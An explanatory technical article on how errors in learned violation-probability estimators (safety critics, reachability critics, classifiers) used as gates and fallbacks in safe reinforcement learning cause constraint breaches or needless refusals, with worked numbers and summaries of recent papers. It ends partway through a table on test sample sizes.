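# Errors in learned violation-probability estimators and how they lead to constraint breaches in safe reinforcement learning

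## What does a violation estimator predict, and how is it used?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent acts in an environment, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. Safe reinforcement learning adds constraints that the agent should satisfy during training, after it, or both. For example, a walking robot should not fall over, and a robot arm should not hit a person.

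For many such constraints, nobody can specify in advance which actions will lead to a violation. A fall is easy to recognise, for example, but nobody can list every combination of joint angles, speeds and motor commands that leads to one. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls these constraints implicit and notes that they require a learned function to check whether a state and an action meet the requirement. Such a function is called a violation estimator, and it scores how likely an action in a given state is to lead to a constraint violation. Its simplest use is in a gate, a rule that executes an action if its estimated violation probability is at or below a threshold and refuses it otherwise. Because the estimate is never exact, a gate executes some unsafe actions and refuses some safe ones. These errors depend first on what the estimator learns to predict, and papers that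 all use the term "risk" train their models on quite different targets.

### The constrained decision process

The usual mathematical setting is the Markov decision process. At each step the environment is in some state s, such as the positions and velocities of a robot's joints. The agent picks an action a, the environment moves to a new state s′ with a probability that depends only on s and a, and the agent receives a reward. A policy π is the agent's rule for picking actions. A constrained Markov decision process adds a cost function c, which assigns a cost to unsafe states or actions, and a limit on that cost.

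*A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) reviews seven common ways to write a safety constraint, three of which are easy to confuse. One of these three, which is very popular, requires the expected cumulative cost to be at most a threshold ξ. The expected cumulative cost is the total cost over an episode, averaged over all the episodes the policy might produce.

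E[c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + …] ≤ ξ

Here γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that gives later costs less weight. A joint chance constraint caps the probability that an episode contains any violation at all:

P(at least one state in the episode is unsafe) ≤ ξ

The strictest version demands safety at every step, with probability 1.

Policies with the same expected cumulative cost can have very different violation probabilities. If each unsafe step has a cost of 1 and costs are not discounted, a policy that takes exactly one unsafe step in every episode has an expected cumulative cost of 1. So does a policy that takes 100 unsafe steps in one episode out of 100 and none in the rest. The probability of a violation in an episode is 100% under the first policy and 1% under the second, and neither policy is safe at every step.

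The probability of any violation cannot exceed the expected number of unsafe steps. Wachi and colleagues describe how control theorists use this inequality to replace the chance constraint, which is hard to optimise directly, with a cumulative one. Capping the expected count at 0.01 guarantees a violation probability of at most 1%, but it also rules out a policy that is unsafe in one episode out of 100 if that episode has several unsafe steps, even though the policy meets the 1% limit. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, also stress that a suitable cumulative limit can imply the probabilistic one without being equivalent to it. Their method trains policies under the probabilistic constraint directly, and they ran the resulting policies on a Unitree G1 humanoid and a small Crazyflie drone. Much of the field still uses the cumulative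 form. Rao, Jayanth and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, object that the standard methods for constrained decision processes bound only expected cumulative costs.

If every episode ends at its first violation, the undiscounted violation count can only be 0 or 1, so its average equals the probability of a violation. Safety critics usually rely on the assumption that episodes end this way.

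### Classifiers and safety critics

The plainest violation estimator is a classifier of immediate violations. Its training data are recorded pairs of states and actions, each with a label c: 1 if a violation followed at the next step, 0 if not. The model outputs a number p between 0 and 1, and training minimises the cross-entropy loss

−[c · log p + (1 − c) · log(1 − p)]

This loss is highest for confident mistakes. When a violation occurs, an output of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69, and an output of 0.01 gives a loss of 4.6. Given unlimited data and a flexible enough model, the output with the lowest average loss is the true frequency of violations for that state and action. *Learning to be Safe* (Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2020) notes that ordinary supervised learning is enough to estimate this frequency.

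The short horizon is a problem because a violation can become unavoidable before it falls within the horizon. A car travelling at 100 km/h, 30 metres from a wall, covers less than three metres in the next tenth of a second, so the classifier can correctly predict a risk near zero even though braking can no longer prevent the crash.

A safety critic looks further ahead. It is a violation estimator that learns recursively to predict violations at any later step. With c now marking whether the current state is a violation, its defining equation is

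Q(s, a) = c + (1 − c) · γ · E[Q(s′, a′)]

where a′ is the action the policy takes in the next state. If the current state is already a violation, the target is 1 and the recursion stops. If it is not, the target is the discounted estimate for the next step. In training, the algorithm draws recorded transitions, computes the right-hand side with a slowly updated copy of the network, and reduces the squared difference between the two sides. So only the transitions that contain a violation carry a hard label. Everywhere else the critic learns from its own predictions one step later.

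The equation also makes the score depend on the policy that acts afterwards. Data from an early, unsafe policy make even safe actions look dangerous, because unsafe ones followed. Srinivasan and colleagues therefore trained the critic on the behaviour of the policy with the gate in place.

Unrolling the recursion shows that the output is the sum, over all future steps k, of γᵏ times the probability that the first violation happens at step k. With a discount γ of 0.99, a violation that is certain to occur 100 steps from now scores 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37, the same as a 37% chance of a violation right now. With a discount of 0.9, the certain violation would score less than 0.0001.

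The score can still be read as a probability if we imagine that the episode stops at random, with a 1% chance at each step. It is then the probability that a violation occurs before the episode stops. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (Yun, Li and Azizan, 2026) gives this random-horizon interpretation, and another based on arrival times, for a closely related quantity, the discounted value of reaching a safe set. But real episodes don't stop this way, and *Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2020) notes that the critic equals the plain probability of a future violation only when the discount is exactly 1.

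Discounting can only lower the score, so even a perfectly trained critic understates the probability of an eventual violation. With a discount of 0.99, a gate with a threshold of 0.2 will admit an action that makes a violation certain, provided the violation is at least 161 steps ahead. With a threshold of 0.05, the violation must be at least 299 steps ahead. For a robot that picks 50 actions a second, these distances are about three and six seconds. Designers accept this because the discount limits how far back the failure signal travels. In practice they tune the discount and threshold together, as Thananjeyan and colleagues did. A threshold of 0.05 on such a critic is therefore a tuning parameter and should not be read as a 5% violation rate.

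### Reachability critics

A reachability critic predicts how bad the worst future moment will be. The idea comes from Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, a branch of control theory that computes from which states a system can still avoid failure. It starts from a signed harm function h(s), positive when the state violates the constraint and negative when it does not, with the size showing by how much. Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *FAITH*, define h for a humanoid robot as the deepest penetration of any point of its body into a protected region. The ideal critic gives, for a state and an action, the lowest peak of h that any later behaviour could still achieve:

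Q(s, a) = max{h(s), min over a′ of Q(s′, a′)}

A state is feasible if its value is zero or below, which means that some way of continuing keeps the system out of the unsafe set forever. A positive value means that a violation is unavoidable. The car near the wall would get a positive value while its h was still negative. Some papers reverse the sign convention. *CrossSafe* (2026), which builds safety filters that work across different robots, uses negative values for failure.

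Unlike a safety critic, this reachability critic outputs a margin in the units of h, so it makes no sense to compare its output with a probability threshold such as 0.05. It also assumes the best possible behaviour from the next step on, whereas a safety critic assumes the current policy. By contrast, the reachability critic in *λ-Reachability* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) learns the worst future value under a given policy, so that it can serve as a monitor for that policy.

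Training needs a discount here too. Without one, repeated updates have no guarantee of settling on a single answer. Zhang and colleagues train on the target

y = (1 − γ) · h(s) + γ · max{h(s), Q(s′, a′)}

with a squared loss, where a′ comes from a backup policy that learns to minimise the critic's value. The mixing term (1 − γ) · h(s) pulls each estimate towards the present. Suppose h stands at −1 for the next 100 steps and then, unavoidably, jumps to +0.5 and stays there. The true peak is +0.5. At a discount of 0.99 the equation gives −1 + 1.5 × 0.99¹⁰⁰, about −0.45, and the action counts as feasible. In this example the sign comes out right only when the violation lies within 40 steps.

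*Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function* (2026) criticises earlier discounted versions for changing the meaning of reachability, and proposes one that preserves the boundary between safe and unsafe. Chen and colleagues replace the single-step target with the worst harm observed over a random number of steps, which lets them extend the horizon without destabilising training. The more common remedy is to raise the discount factor towards 1 during training. The baseline that Chen and colleagues compare against ends at 0.99, the value in the example.

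### Gate, penalty and fallback

In *MESA*, Luo, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021) list three ways to use the score from a safety critic, a learned violation estimator: filter out dangerous actions, add the score to the policy's training objective, or hand control to another policy when the score is high. They also note that the agent's safety depends largely on how accurate the learned risk measure is.

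*Learning to be Safe*, by Srinivasan and colleagues, combined filtering and penalty in 2020. They credit earlier work by Geibel and Wysotzki, who added a risk estimate to Q-learning in 2005, and by Hans and colleagues, who paired a learned safety function with a backup policy in 2008. Their new proposal was to train the critic where failure is tolerable, such as in simulation, and then use it on a harder task. On the new task, the filter sets the probability of every action scoring above the threshold to zero. In practice, the program samples a few candidate actions, discards those above the threshold and picks among the rest. If none remain, it takes the candidate with the lowest score.

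The penalty changes the policy itself. Training maximises reward plus ν · (ε − Q), where ε is the threshold and ν is a weight that the algorithm adjusts during training. The added term lowers the objective when an action scores above the threshold, so the policy learns to propose fewer such actions. The penalty alone can't block an action at the moment it is chosen, so the 2020 method also kept the gate.

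Srinivasan and colleagues tested their critic on a simulated walker crossing a plane, a four-legged robot and a robot hand turning a cube. The four-legged robot fell in about 5% of cases while learning to run faster, and the same learner without a critic fell about three times as often. With the critic, the robot hand dropped the cube less often than with any other method, though the learner without a critic turned the cube better.

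A further test varied the threshold as the walker tried to reach a goal behind two lava pits, with random noise on its movements. It could cross a narrow bridge between the pits or take a longer route around them. Over several trials, it consistently took the longer route at a threshold of 0.05 and crossed the bridge at 0.2, so the threshold controlled how much risk it took. The experiment did not test whether the scores matched real failure rates, and two thresholds in one toy environment would hardly be enough to establish that.

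*Recovery RL*, from the same year, developed the third option. It trains a task policy to pursue only the reward and a separate recovery policy to lower the critic's score. Whenever the task policy proposes an action that scores above the threshold, the recovery policy acts in its place. A policy or action that takes over after a refusal is called a fallback. Thananjeyan and colleagues gave the same pretrained critic to most of the other methods, including penalty methods and the one from *Learning to be Safe*, so the comparison mostly isolates how each method uses the score. Recovery RL's ratio of task successes to constraint violations was 2 to 20 times that of the next best method in six simulated tasks, and 3 times on a surgical robot arm. The comparison may favor Recovery RL, because they tuned the discount and the threshold for it first and then reused those values for the other methods.

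They analyzed the remaining violations and found that, in most tasks, the recovery policy was already in control when the violation happened. The gate had blocked the action, but the recovery policy failed to prevent the violation, perhaps because the block came too late. On a block-extraction task, a recovery policy that planned ahead with a learned dynamics model clearly outperformed one trained on the critic alone, and they suspect that planning made up for errors in the critic.

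A hard switch can also make motion jittery. Rao and colleagues report that this happens when the task policy takes no account of safety, because it repeatedly moves toward the boundary and the filter repeatedly corrects it. Recovery RL reduces the problem by training the task policy as if its proposed action, rather than the one executed, had produced the outcome, so that it learns which proposals lead to an intervention.

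In FAITH, the 2026 system with the humanoid, a task policy proposes joint movements and a second network corrects them. The second network's training loss is the size of its correction plus a heavily weighted penalty, which applies when the reachability critic's value for the corrected action, plus a safety margin, is above zero. When no action passes this test, the network moves towards the one with the lowest predicted peak harm, so it also serves as the fallback. The task policy trains with the second network in place and receives only the task reward. Zhang and colleagues chose this design because a penalty in the task policy's own objective permits violations if its weight is small and makes the robot too cautious if its weight is large.

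FAITH was tested in simulation over 4,096 episodes per task. When the robot had to walk while keeping out of protected regions, FAITH kept 99.95% of episodes safe (all but about two), compared with 80.37% without a filter. A filter built on a simplified model of the robot's motion matched the 99.95% in its two most cautious settings, but with a lower task return. In a harder task, where the robot was shoved at the start, FAITH kept 85.45% of episodes safe, less than a percentage point more than the best of the simpler filters. It often did this by letting the robot fall away from the protected region.

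Training the filter still involves a trade-off between safety and reward. On a one-dimensional test problem where the reward lies outside the safe zone, cutting the maximum penalty weight to a quarter of its original value reduced the share of safe episodes from 100% to about 0.01%. According to the paper, discounting, finite weights and learning errors leave the controller without a formal guarantee. The trials on the physical robot were demonstrations without failure statistics.

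### False admissions and false rejections

A gate's false admission rate is the share of unsafe actions that it admits, and its false rejection rate is the share of safe actions that it refuses. Papers call the false admission rate either a false positive rate or a false negative rate, depending on whether they count safe or unsafe actions as positive, so readers need to check which convention a reported figure uses.

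If 100 of 10,000 proposed actions are unsafe, a gate that admits 5 of the unsafe ones and refuses 990 of the safe ones has a false admission rate of 5% and a false rejection rate of 10%. More than 90% of its 1,085 refusals are needless. Lowering the threshold cannot add false admissions and will usually remove some, but it adds needless refusals. The gate also checks hundreds of actions in an episode, so an error that is unlikely in any one decision can be likely to occur at least once in the episode.

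These definitions assume that someone can tell which actions are unsafe. In a deterministic environment, an action is unsafe if it leads to a violation. If outcomes are random, each action has a true violation probability, and we can naturally call an action unsafe if that probability exceeds the threshold. Experimenters rarely know the true probability. Chen and colleagues, for example, label each state by whether the rest of a recorded run stayed safe, and acknowledge that these labels can be biased because the runs are finite.

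Violations can also occur by chance, without any error by the estimator. If a gate with a 5% threshold admits actions whose true risk is 4%, it is working as designed, but one in 25 of those actions will end in a violation. This randomness in the environment, like the noise on the walker's movements near the lava, is called aleatoric uncertainty. More data makes it possible to estimate this randomness better but doesn't reduce it, whereas it does reduce epistemic uncertainty, which comes from training the estimator on too few cases like the present one.

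A single score does not show whether it reflects observed risk or missing data. An estimator may output 0.04 for a bridge because 40 of 1,000 recorded crossings ended in a fall, or because the training data include no bridge of that kind and the network happens to output 0.04. The gate makes the same decision in both cases. The safety proof in *Learning to be Safe* rules out the second case by assuming that the critic is exact for every state and action in its training data and that those data cover everything the agent will meet later. Srinivasan and colleagues did not impose these assumptions in their experiments, and they left queries outside the training data for later work.

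## How does an estimation error become a breach or a needless refusal?

### One gate in numbers

Suppose a policy proposes 10,000 actions, 2% of them unsafe, to a gate that admits 10% of the unsafe actions and rejects 5% of the safe ones.

| | Unsafe actions | Safe actions |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed | 200 | 9,800 |
| Admitted | 20 | 9,310 |
| Refused | 180 | 490 |

The gate lets 20 unsafe actions through, and 490 of its 670 refusals (73%) are needless. If every admitted unsafe action causes a breach, the risk per step is 20 in 10,000, or 0.2%. An episode of 200 steps stays safe only if all 200 steps do, so the chance of a breach is

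1 − (1 − 0.002)²⁰⁰ ≈ 33%

To keep that chance at 1%, the risk per step has to fall to about 0.005%. If 2% of proposed actions are unsafe, the false admission rate can be at most about 0.25%, which means admitting one in every 400 unsafe actions.

A designer can get there by lowering the threshold, but the gate will then refuse many more safe actions. Suppose the scores of safe and unsafe actions follow bell curves of the same width. Error rates of 10% and 5% fix the distance between the two curves, and at that distance a false admission rate of 0.25% comes with a false rejection rate of about 45%. The gate would refuse more than 4,400 of the 9,800 safe actions. Only an estimator that moves the curves further apart can lower both rates together.

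The 33% figure assumes that every admitted unsafe action leads to a breach, that every admitted safe action and every fallback action is harmless, that the share of unsafe proposals stays at 2%, and that errors at different steps are independent. The last assumption is doubtful for a neural network, which tends to give neighbouring states similar scores, so its errors tend to cluster. With the same average risk of 0.2% per step, the chance of a breach could be as low as 0.2% if all the errors fall in the same few episodes, or as high as 40% if no episode contains more than one.

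The share of unsafe proposals matters just as much. If 10% of a bolder policy's proposals are unsafe, the same gate admits an unsafe action with a probability of 1% per step, and the chance of a breach in 200 steps rises to 87%. The false admission rate is therefore of little use for predicting breaches without knowing which policy is making the proposals.

### Which scores add up over an episode

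Multiplying the probabilities of staying safe at each step is right for a classifier of immediate violations, because its score covers only the next step and each step brings a new risk. With a 5% threshold, a policy that took the full 5% risk at every step would almost certainly cause a breach within 200 steps.

The designer therefore has to start with a limit for the episode and divide it up. *Planning on a (Risk) Budget* (2021) writes the limit on the probability of any collision within T steps as ρ₀ + δT, where ρ₀ is a fixed allowance and δ is a rate per step. For a limit on a single task, the designer sets δ to zero. For a limit per million steps of operation, the designer sets ρ₀ to zero and δ to the permitted probability divided by a million.

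The same multiplication is wrong for a safety critic that predicts all later violations under the policy in use. If a robot is walking towards a bridge 100 steps away and has a 5% chance of falling there, an exact, undiscounted critic gives a score of 0.05 at every step on the way. Treating those 100 scores as separate risks would give a 99.4% chance of a fall, but they all refer to the same fall, which has a probability of 5%.

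Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding*, prove a result of this kind for language models. A language model writes its response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Their gate admits a candidate token only if the estimated probability that the finished response will be safe, given the text so far and that token, reaches a threshold c. If the estimates are exact and every step offers at least one admissible token, the chance of a safe response is at least c, however long the response is. The proof uses the fact that removing the options that score below c from a set whose average is at least c can only raise the average.

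Risks accumulate over steps if the critic assumes that a different policy will take over at the next step. Suppose that each action of the task policy carries a 1% chance of a crash, and that a backup policy never crashes. A critic trained for the backup policy scores each action 0.01, the risk of taking that action and then handing over control. A gate that admits scores up to 0.01 lets every action through, so the backup policy never takes over. After 200 steps the chance of a crash is 87%, although every score was correct.

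*RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) uses a critic of this type and deals with the problem by requiring the thresholds to sum to no more than the limit for the episode. For an episode of T steps and a limit ε, each step can have a threshold of ε/T. A 1% limit over 200 steps leaves 0.005% per step, as in the simple gate example. The guarantee also assumes that the backup policy meets the limit from every starting state and that the gate can check its condition correctly.

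*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) shows that a shield can allow a breach even when its designer knows every probability. A shield uses a model of the environment to decide which actions to block. A common version blocks an action only if it raises the risk by more than a set factor. In the paper's example, where the risk limit is 10%, such a shield allows two successive actions that each pass this test but together exceed the limit. Whether the second action is acceptable depends on what the agent did before. *ProSh* (2025) addresses this by attaching a risk budget to each state, which is the expected discounted cost that the agent may still incur from there.

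Episode length still matters for a critic that correctly targets the gated policy. Its scores must not be multiplied across steps, but each new action is another chance for error, and admitting one bad action can put the agent in a state from which no later action can prevent a breach.

### A margin for the estimator's error

If the designer knows how large the estimator's error can be, a margin on the threshold makes up for it. Let q be the true risk of an action and q̂ the estimate, and suppose the two never differ by more than d. The designer wants to admit only actions with a true risk of at most e, and therefore sets the gate to admit an action when

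q̂ ≤ e − d

Every admitted action satisfies q ≤ q̂ + d ≤ e, so its true risk stays within the limit. Every refused action has q̂ > e − d, so q ≥ q̂ − d > e − 2d. The gate therefore always admits actions with a true risk of e − 2d or less, but it may refuse actions with a true risk between e − 2d and e, even though they meet the limit.

If the limit is 5% and the maximum error is one percentage point, the gate admits estimates up to 4% and can refuse actions with a true risk just above 3%. With a maximum error of three points, it admits estimates up to 2% and can refuse even an action with no risk, since that action's estimate may be 3%. Once the maximum error exceeds five points, the cut-off is negative and the gate admits nothing.

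Small limits therefore require very accurate estimators. If a designer divides a 1% limit over 200 steps, the threshold at each step is 0.005%, and the maximum error must be smaller than that. An estimator with an error of one percentage point would be useless here, even though that accuracy would be excellent for most purposes.

Safety depends only on how far the estimator understates risk. If it never understates the risk by more than d, every admitted action meets the limit. Overstating the risk of other actions, by any amount, only causes refusals.

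Finding d is harder. The average error on test data can't be used for d, because the guarantee has to hold for the worst admitted action. Work on reachability uses a less conservative margin. *Generating Formal Safety Assurances for High-Dimensional Reachability* (2022) takes a learned value function, which is positive where the system is predicted to stay safe, and looks for the highest value it gives to any state that is actually unsafe under the accompanying policy. If that value is 0.2, every state with a value above 0.2 is safe under this policy. Large errors deep inside the safe region don't affect this margin, because it depends only on the values given to unsafe states.

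Finding this highest value exactly requires solving a difficult optimisation problem over all states, so in practice researchers estimate it from samples. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (2026) explains that the result is therefore only probabilistic and comes with two probabilities. One limits the violation rate inside the corrected safe set, and the other limits the chance that an unrepresentative sample has made the first limit invalid. The corrected set can therefore still contain unsafe states.

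### How errors grow in a recursive critic

For a safety critic, the maximum error d can be far larger than the error visible in training. Suppose training has gone well and the two sides of the critic's recursive equation differ by at most r for every state and action. Let D be the largest difference between the learned critic and the exact one. Part of the error at one step is the mismatch r, and the rest is the error at the next step, multiplied by the discount γ:

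D ≤ r + γD, and therefore D ≤ r / (1 − γ)

With a discount of 0.99, the error can be 100 times the mismatch. A mismatch of 0.001 adds a millionth to a squared training loss, yet it can produce an error of 0.1. An action with a true score of 0.12 could then receive a score of 0.02 and be allowed because that is below a threshold of 0.05.

This worst case requires the mismatches to have the same sign at every step. Mismatches of opposite sign partly cancel. In an episode limited to 200 steps, the factor is about 87 instead of 100. A discount of 0.9 reduces the factor to 10, but the critic then gives little weight to distant violations. With a discount of exactly 1, the formula gives no finite limit.

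The formula and the margin rule together determine how accurate the training has to be. At a threshold of 0.05 and a discount of 0.99, a mismatch of 0.0005 makes the margin as large as the threshold. The mismatch has to stay below that level for every state and action the recursion can reach, including those absent from the training data, and a low training loss does not establish that it does.

The error limit for reachability critics with a fixed horizon grows in a similar way. *Certified Approximate Reachability (CARe)* (2025) proves that the error of a learned value function is at most ε₁ + ε₂(T − t), which increases linearly with the time remaining, T − t. The term ε₂ limits how far the network departs from the governing equation at any moment. A designer could use this error limit as d in the margin rule, whereas an ordinary safety critic rarely provides a limit that can be used this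 way.

A critic can also satisfy its recursion exactly and still give the wrong risk for the gated policy, because it has learned the risk of a different policy. A critic trained for the task policy without its gate counts crashes that the gate would have prevented, so the gate refuses actions needlessly. A critic trained for a very cautious backup policy leaves out the risk from the task policy's later actions. Thananjeyan and colleagues and Srinivasan and colleagues therefore train the critic on the policy as it runs with the gate in place.

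The quality of the fallback policy also affects the scores. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dead-Ends Avoidance and Recovery* (2023) defines a dead end as a state from which even the best safe policy cannot avoid a violation. A critic that evaluates a weaker safe policy will mark additional states as unsafe because that policy would fail there. Those scores are correct for the weaker policy, but a better fallback would make the refusals unnecessary.

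Changing the threshold also changes the policy that the critic should evaluate. A score learned with a threshold of 0.05 estimates an action's risk when the gate also applies 0.05 at all later steps. If an operator loosens the threshold to 0.2, the agent will take greater risks after that action, so the action's true risk goes up and the old score understates it.

### Random and adversarial errors of the same size

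A maximum error doesn't show which actions the errors affect. An error changes a gate's decision only if it moves an action's estimated violation probability across the threshold. Errors of a given size do the most harm when they make unsafe actions look safer and safe ones look riskier.

Einbinder and colleagues measured this difference in a small simulation. They used a vocabulary of 50 tokens with true safety values spaced evenly from 0 to 1, and varied how often the base model chose each token. In the adversarial case, they shifted every estimate by the maximum permitted error towards the wrong side of the threshold. In the random case, they drew each error uniformly from the range between minus and plus that maximum. They computed how often the gated model chose a token whose true value was below the threshold, averaging the random case over 400 draws.

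| How the base model's choices are distributed | Maximum error | Bad choices, adversarial error | Bad choices, random error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly | 0.05 | 11.8% | 2.5% |
| Evenly | 0.20 | 52.9% | 12.2% |
| In two groups, mostly away from the threshold | 0.20 | 27.8% | 4.6% |
| In one group just below the threshold | 0.05 | 58.2% | 11.5% |
| In one group just below the threshold | 0.10 | 86.2% | 27.1% |

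Across all ten reported settings, adversarial error produced roughly three to six times as many bad choices. The distribution of the values also mattered. An adversarial error of 0.05 did more damage when most choices were just below the threshold than an error of 0.20 did when most were further away.

In the second row, 32 bad tokens fall below the threshold of 0.65. An adversarial error of 0.20 lifts 9 of them over the threshold and pushes 10 of the 18 good tokens under it. The model then chooses among 9 bad tokens and 8 good ones, so it makes a bad choice in 9 cases out of 17, or 53%. The false admission rate is 9 out of 32, or 28%. Einbinder and colleagues call the 53% a "false-acceptance rate", but it measures the share of bad tokens among those chosen, which also depends on how many good tokens the gate has refused.

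The comparison is slightly uneven, because uniform random errors average only half the maximum size. If every random error had the full size of 0.20 and only its direction were random, the second row would show bad choices in about a quarter of cases. That is still only half the adversarial figure, so direction makes a large difference even when the average error size is equal.

Tests on real language models support the same conclusion. Einbinder and colleagues added random noise to the estimates at every token, with a standard deviation of up to twice the estimates' normal variation within a response. Across three sets of prompts, 92.5% to 93.5% of responses were harmless without noise and 87.5% to 94.5% with the most noise, compared with 76% to 86% for the base model without a gate. The gate probably still works because the noise changes at every token, so a response that has started to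 go wrong is unlikely to pass the many remaining checks by chance. Repeated checks would not protect against a persistent blind spot in the estimator, which this experiment did not test.

The harmlessness figures come from a language model judge, which agreed with human labels on 91.4% of 280 examples. The same model labeled the estimator's training data, so the estimator and the test may share some mistakes.

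### What refusals cost

Needless refusals also accumulate. The gate with a false rejection rate of 5% averages almost ten per 200-step episode, and almost every episode has at least one. They do not necessarily reduce the reward, since the agent may have other good actions available.

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that a correct filter does not reduce long-run performance. Such a filter leaves every safe action unchanged and replaces every unsafe one with a safe one. An action counts as safe only if it is certain to keep the system in the largest set of states from which it can avoid failure forever. The paper treats the filter as part of the environment, so the agent can propose any action and learns from the result.

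The proof compares the best return when the agent may choose only safe actions with the best return when it may propose any action and the filter replaces unsafe ones with safe ones. Since the filter never changes a safe action, the agent can still carry out every safe action, and it can't carry out an unsafe one. The possible behaviours are therefore the same in both settings, and so is the best return. An algorithm that finds the best policy with the filter in place has also found the best safe policy.

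The theorem requires that such a perfect filter exists, that the filter, dynamics and rewards do not change over time, that every episode starts in the safe set, and that the rewards are bounded. The learning algorithm must also satisfy its usual conditions for convergence, such as sufficient exploration. The result covers only final performance, so a filter may still slow down or speed up learning. It also applies only to constraints that must hold with certainty, which excludes a constraint that limits an action's risk to 5%.

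The proof shows that a filter that refuses some safe actions shrinks the set of possible behaviours. The agent loses no long-run value if an equally good route remains, but may lose a lot if the filter blocks the only route to the goal. If the best remaining action at each step is worse than the best safe action by at most k in long-run value, the total loss is at most k/(1 − γ), so small losses can accumulate here too.

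A filter that admits some unsafe actions enlarges the set of actions available to the agent. The agent can then leave the safe set of states, and no policy can rule out a failure from outside it. If an unsafe action earns a high reward, the best policy under the faulty filter may use it, and may achieve a higher return than any safe policy. A learning algorithm that correctly converges to the best policy will then learn unsafe behaviour. A filter that keeps learning during training also breaks the assumption that the environment, as the agent experiences it, stays fixed.

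When the limit is probabilistic, a shield can refuse actions needlessly even with exact knowledge. Heck and colleagues prove this with an example in which the agent reaches one of two states with equal probability. In each state it can choose a safe action or one that leads to failure, and the limit on failure is 50%. A policy can take the dangerous action in one of the states and stay within the limit, but if it does so in both, it always fails. The shield has information only about the state the agent has reached, not about what the agent would have done in the other. To guarantee the limit, it has to block the dangerous action in at least one of the states, so it interferes with some policy that was already within the limit.

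Einbinder and colleagues derive a limit on needless interventions for an exact estimator. If each prompt has a 10% chance of an unsafe response, a threshold of 0.5 disrupts at most 11% of the responses that would have been safe, regardless of their length. The limit rises to 44% at a threshold of 0.8 and to 100% at 0.9, where it guarantees nothing. For a learned estimator, they use a sample of safe responses to set a threshold that disrupts no more than a chosen share of them. This works with any estimator, but it controls only needless interventions. A poor estimator needs a laxer threshold to stay within the chosen share, so it blocks fewer unsafe responses.

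Oh and colleagues also tested two imperfect filters on a simulated car. Both used the same method to learn a fallback policy and a safety value function. One used the learned value to decide whether an action was safe. The other simulated the proposed action followed by up to 100 steps of the fallback, and allowed the action only if the car could stop without a violation. The simulation filter had no violations in five training runs on each of two tasks. Errors in the learned function caused some violations with the value filter, though fewer than with either of two methods that had no filter.

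Both filters led to nearly the same return on the task of reaching a goal, but when the task was to drive fast around a circle inside a wall, the policy trained with the simulation filter earned a clearly higher return than the one trained with the value filter. Needless refusals by the value filter may explain this difference, but the experiment did not measure them. The comparison also depends on an accurate simulator and on a car that is safe when it stands still, whereas a walking robot or an aircraft has no such safe state.

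### When the fallback fails

In the gate calculation, the fallback never causes a breach. If it instead causes one in 1% of cases, the 670 refusals add about 7 breaches to the 20 from admitted actions, and the chance of a breach in 200 steps rises from 33% to 41%. Even if the gate admitted no unsafe actions, about 13% of episodes would still have a breach.

A stricter threshold can then make a breach more likely. At the threshold that lowers the false admission rate to 0.25%, the gate refuses about 4,600 of the 10,000 actions, and the fallback fails in 46 of these cases. The chance of a breach in an episode rises to 61%. This assumes that the fallback is as likely to fail after a needless refusal as after a justified one. In practice it should fail less often from safe states, but the designer has to measure how much less often before lowering the threshold.

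Some fallbacks use the least bad of the rejected options. In the language-model system, the program draws up to 40 candidate tokens, and if all of them fail the gate's test, it uses the one with the highest score anyway. This fallback was uncommon in most settings, but its rate reached about 70% on one set of prompts at the strictest threshold.

Training a better fallback has its own risks. *SEVI* (2026), a system for physical robots, switches to its recovery policy when an action scores as too risky or when the critic has too little data to estimate its risk. A recovery policy has to work close to failure, where a robot can damage itself by experimenting. *SEVI* therefore trains the recovery policy on recorded examples of corrections and keeps its actions close to the recorded ones. As a result, the policy is least reliable in emergencies unlike any in the recordings.

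### Outcomes that nobody observes

When the gate refuses an action, the environment carries out the fallback instead, and the training data record only the fallback's outcome. The gate may therefore repeat a false rejection indefinitely, because the rejection produces no evidence that the action was safe. If the gate wrongly admits an action and a breach follows, the estimator receives a new example of a violation, which can correct the error.

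This also makes the gate's error rates impossible to calculate from its own records. In the example, the operator sees 9,330 admitted actions and 20 breaches, a breach rate of 0.21%. To calculate the false admission rate, the operator would also need to know that 180 of the 670 refused actions were unsafe, and the false rejection rate requires knowing that the other 490 were safe. The records don't distinguish the two groups. The operator could estimate their sizes by carrying out a random sample of refused actions, but about 27 in every 100 would cause a breach, so such a test belongs in a simulator or a setting where a breach does little harm.

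Attributing an outcome to the wrong action can replace the missing outcomes with false ones. *SafeRL-Kit* (2022), a toolkit for autonomous driving, stores both the action the task policy proposed and the one the recovery policy executed. The task policy trains on its own proposals, as in Recovery RL, but the critic needs the executed actions. If the critic trained on the proposals instead, it would learn to associate a dangerous action with the safe outcome that the recovery policy produced. Its score for the dangerous action would fall with each successful recovery until the gate allowed the action.

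Even when the records are correct, the gate changes the data the estimator keeps learning from. Unsafe actions make up 2% of proposals but only 0.21% of admitted actions, so a gate that works well leaves its estimator with few new violations in its training data.

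## How many violations must the estimator have seen?

The false admission rate is the share of unsafe actions that a gate admits, so only unsafe actions provide evidence about it. A million recorded safe steps only help estimate how often the gate refuses safe actions. Designers therefore have to measure their evidence by the number of violations, which are damaging and, with a good gate, rare.

### What an error-free test can establish

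Suppose a gate admits unsafe actions at a true rate p. If a designer tests it on n independent unsafe actions, the chance that it refuses all of them is (1 − p)ⁿ. When that chance is below 5%, an error-free test rules out a rate of p or higher at 95% confidence. The number of trials needed is

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

| Unsafe actions tested, none admitted | Highest plausible false admission rate | Steps needed at one violation per 1,000 |
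|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 5,000 |
| 50 | 5.8% | 50,000 |
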